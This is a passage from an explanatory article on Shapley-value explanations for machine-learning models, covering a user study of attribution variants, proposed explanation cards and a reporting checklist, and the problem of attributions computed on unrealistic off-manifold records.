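Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto tested how people respond to the different versions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a boosted tree model on each data set.

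Participants saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and a sentence about each. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied which of eight Shapley variants produced the attributions, without telling participants. For comparison, they included some cases with no explanation.

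The table gives odds ratios for three of the variants. A ratio of 1 represents the average explanation when measuring clarity, and having no explanation when measuring confidence or accuracy.

| How the variant replaces inputs | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, replaced inputs drawn together | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, each replaced input drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
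| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Participants gave the highest clarity ratings to the variant that breaks every dependence among the replaced inputs. The researchers tentatively suggest that explanations of the model alone may be easier to understand than ones that also reflect complicated distributions. That doesn't explain why ordinary marginal attributions, which also describe the model, scored no better than conditional ones. The uncertainty ranges for the three clarity scores overlap, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

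The test may also have put conditional attributions at a disadvantage, because participants were often judging poor estimates of them. To make all the variants equally fast, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the attributions. The networks identified the most important input correctly in 80% of cases for ordinary marginal replacement and 82% for separate draws, but only 63% for conditional replacement.

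No variant reliably made decisions more accurate. Conditional attributions and two other variants did make people more confident, which the researchers warn could lead analysts to trust a model too readily. Standard numerical tests of explanations, such as how quickly the model's uncertainty rises when its top-ranked inputs are removed, did not predict which explanations people found clear.

These results are a poor basis for choosing a value function, because a participant looking at four bars cannot tell whether they are correct, and a clear explanation can still be wrong. The results are better evidence that choosing a suitable version is not enough to improve people's decisions.

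### Telling users what the numbers mean

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that people who produce an explanation attach a card stating which conclusions the explanation supports.

One card is for an applicant whom a bank's program turned down for having no savings. According to the card, saving 100 Deutschmarks will reverse the decision as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but changing jobs might. This is useful to someone whose other circumstances may change while she saves, although the card doesn't show which of them will.

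Suppose a doctor uses marginal SHAP values to check a prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient. The attribution for age is negative for this patient and rises with age among similar patients. The doctor may infer that the model would give this patient a higher risk if she were older. Günther and colleagues show a case where the model would give a lower risk. Changing the age input also changes the attributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, so the total can fall even as age's own attribution rises.

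To warn the doctor, they take the 50 most similar patients, vary each one's age with the other inputs fixed, and plot the largest and smallest changes in the output. If the two lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the attributions to predict the effect of changing age.

This check also probes the model by intervening on its inputs. Limiting the check to similar patients should reduce extrapolation, but a card for BMI would still change BMI while keeping height and weight fixed. The card shows whether the attributions match the model's response to such changes, but it doesn't show if the changes are possible.

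Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which from December 2027 will require providers of many high-risk systems to make those systems' outputs interpretable. They have not yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings.

The other proposal, by Sarpong and Commey, is a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Researchers use it to state the value function, the reference data and any known problems, such as correlated features. Since marginal and conditional attributions can have opposite signs, a "Shapley value" reported without this information is hard to interpret.

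The checklist's sample entry for a credit model lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and the ratio of debt to income. But the ratio is computed from income, so if debt is also an input, marginal replacement will create records in which the three numbers contradict one another. A researcher could complete the checklist without checking for this. None of its ten items covers who will use the attributions or for what decision, so a reader may not learn their purpose even when the researcher reports exactly how they were computed.

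### What remains after fixing the question

Stating the question precisely can settle whether a program's outputs for impossible cases are relevant. They matter to an auditor enforcing a rule against reading the gender column, but not to someone comparing how the program treats real men and women.

Many people, such as a rejected applicant, want to know which of their details a program used, but also expect the answer to depend only on how the program treats real applicants. No method can meet both expectations for the earlier pair of programs, which make identical decisions but use different inputs, one gender and the other a matching uniform code. The off-manifold dispute is largely about which expectation to give up.

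Extrapolation is a problem even when the question is clearly about the program. Zhu and Apley found that marginal scores for nearly interchangeable features can differ greatly between networks with similar accuracy. Each set of scores may be correct for its own network. But if a bank retrained such a network every month, its explanations could change completely while its decisions stayed almost the same. An applicant who acted on one month's explanation might find that it no longer applied.

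Setting inputs separately can create unrealistic records on which a model behaves unpredictably. The studies by Chen and colleagues could not reveal this problem because they used linear models, which apply the same weights to every record. Boosted trees and neural networks may behave differently on unrealistic records. A bank that uses one of these models could retrain it several times and see whether the attributions change, but an outside auditor with only black-box access could not.

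An analyst who asks about the data instead avoids the strange records only if they can estimate how the features depend on one another. That can be hard. For example, Borgonovo and colleagues' two conditional scores for the Boston zoning input differed by a factor of 75.
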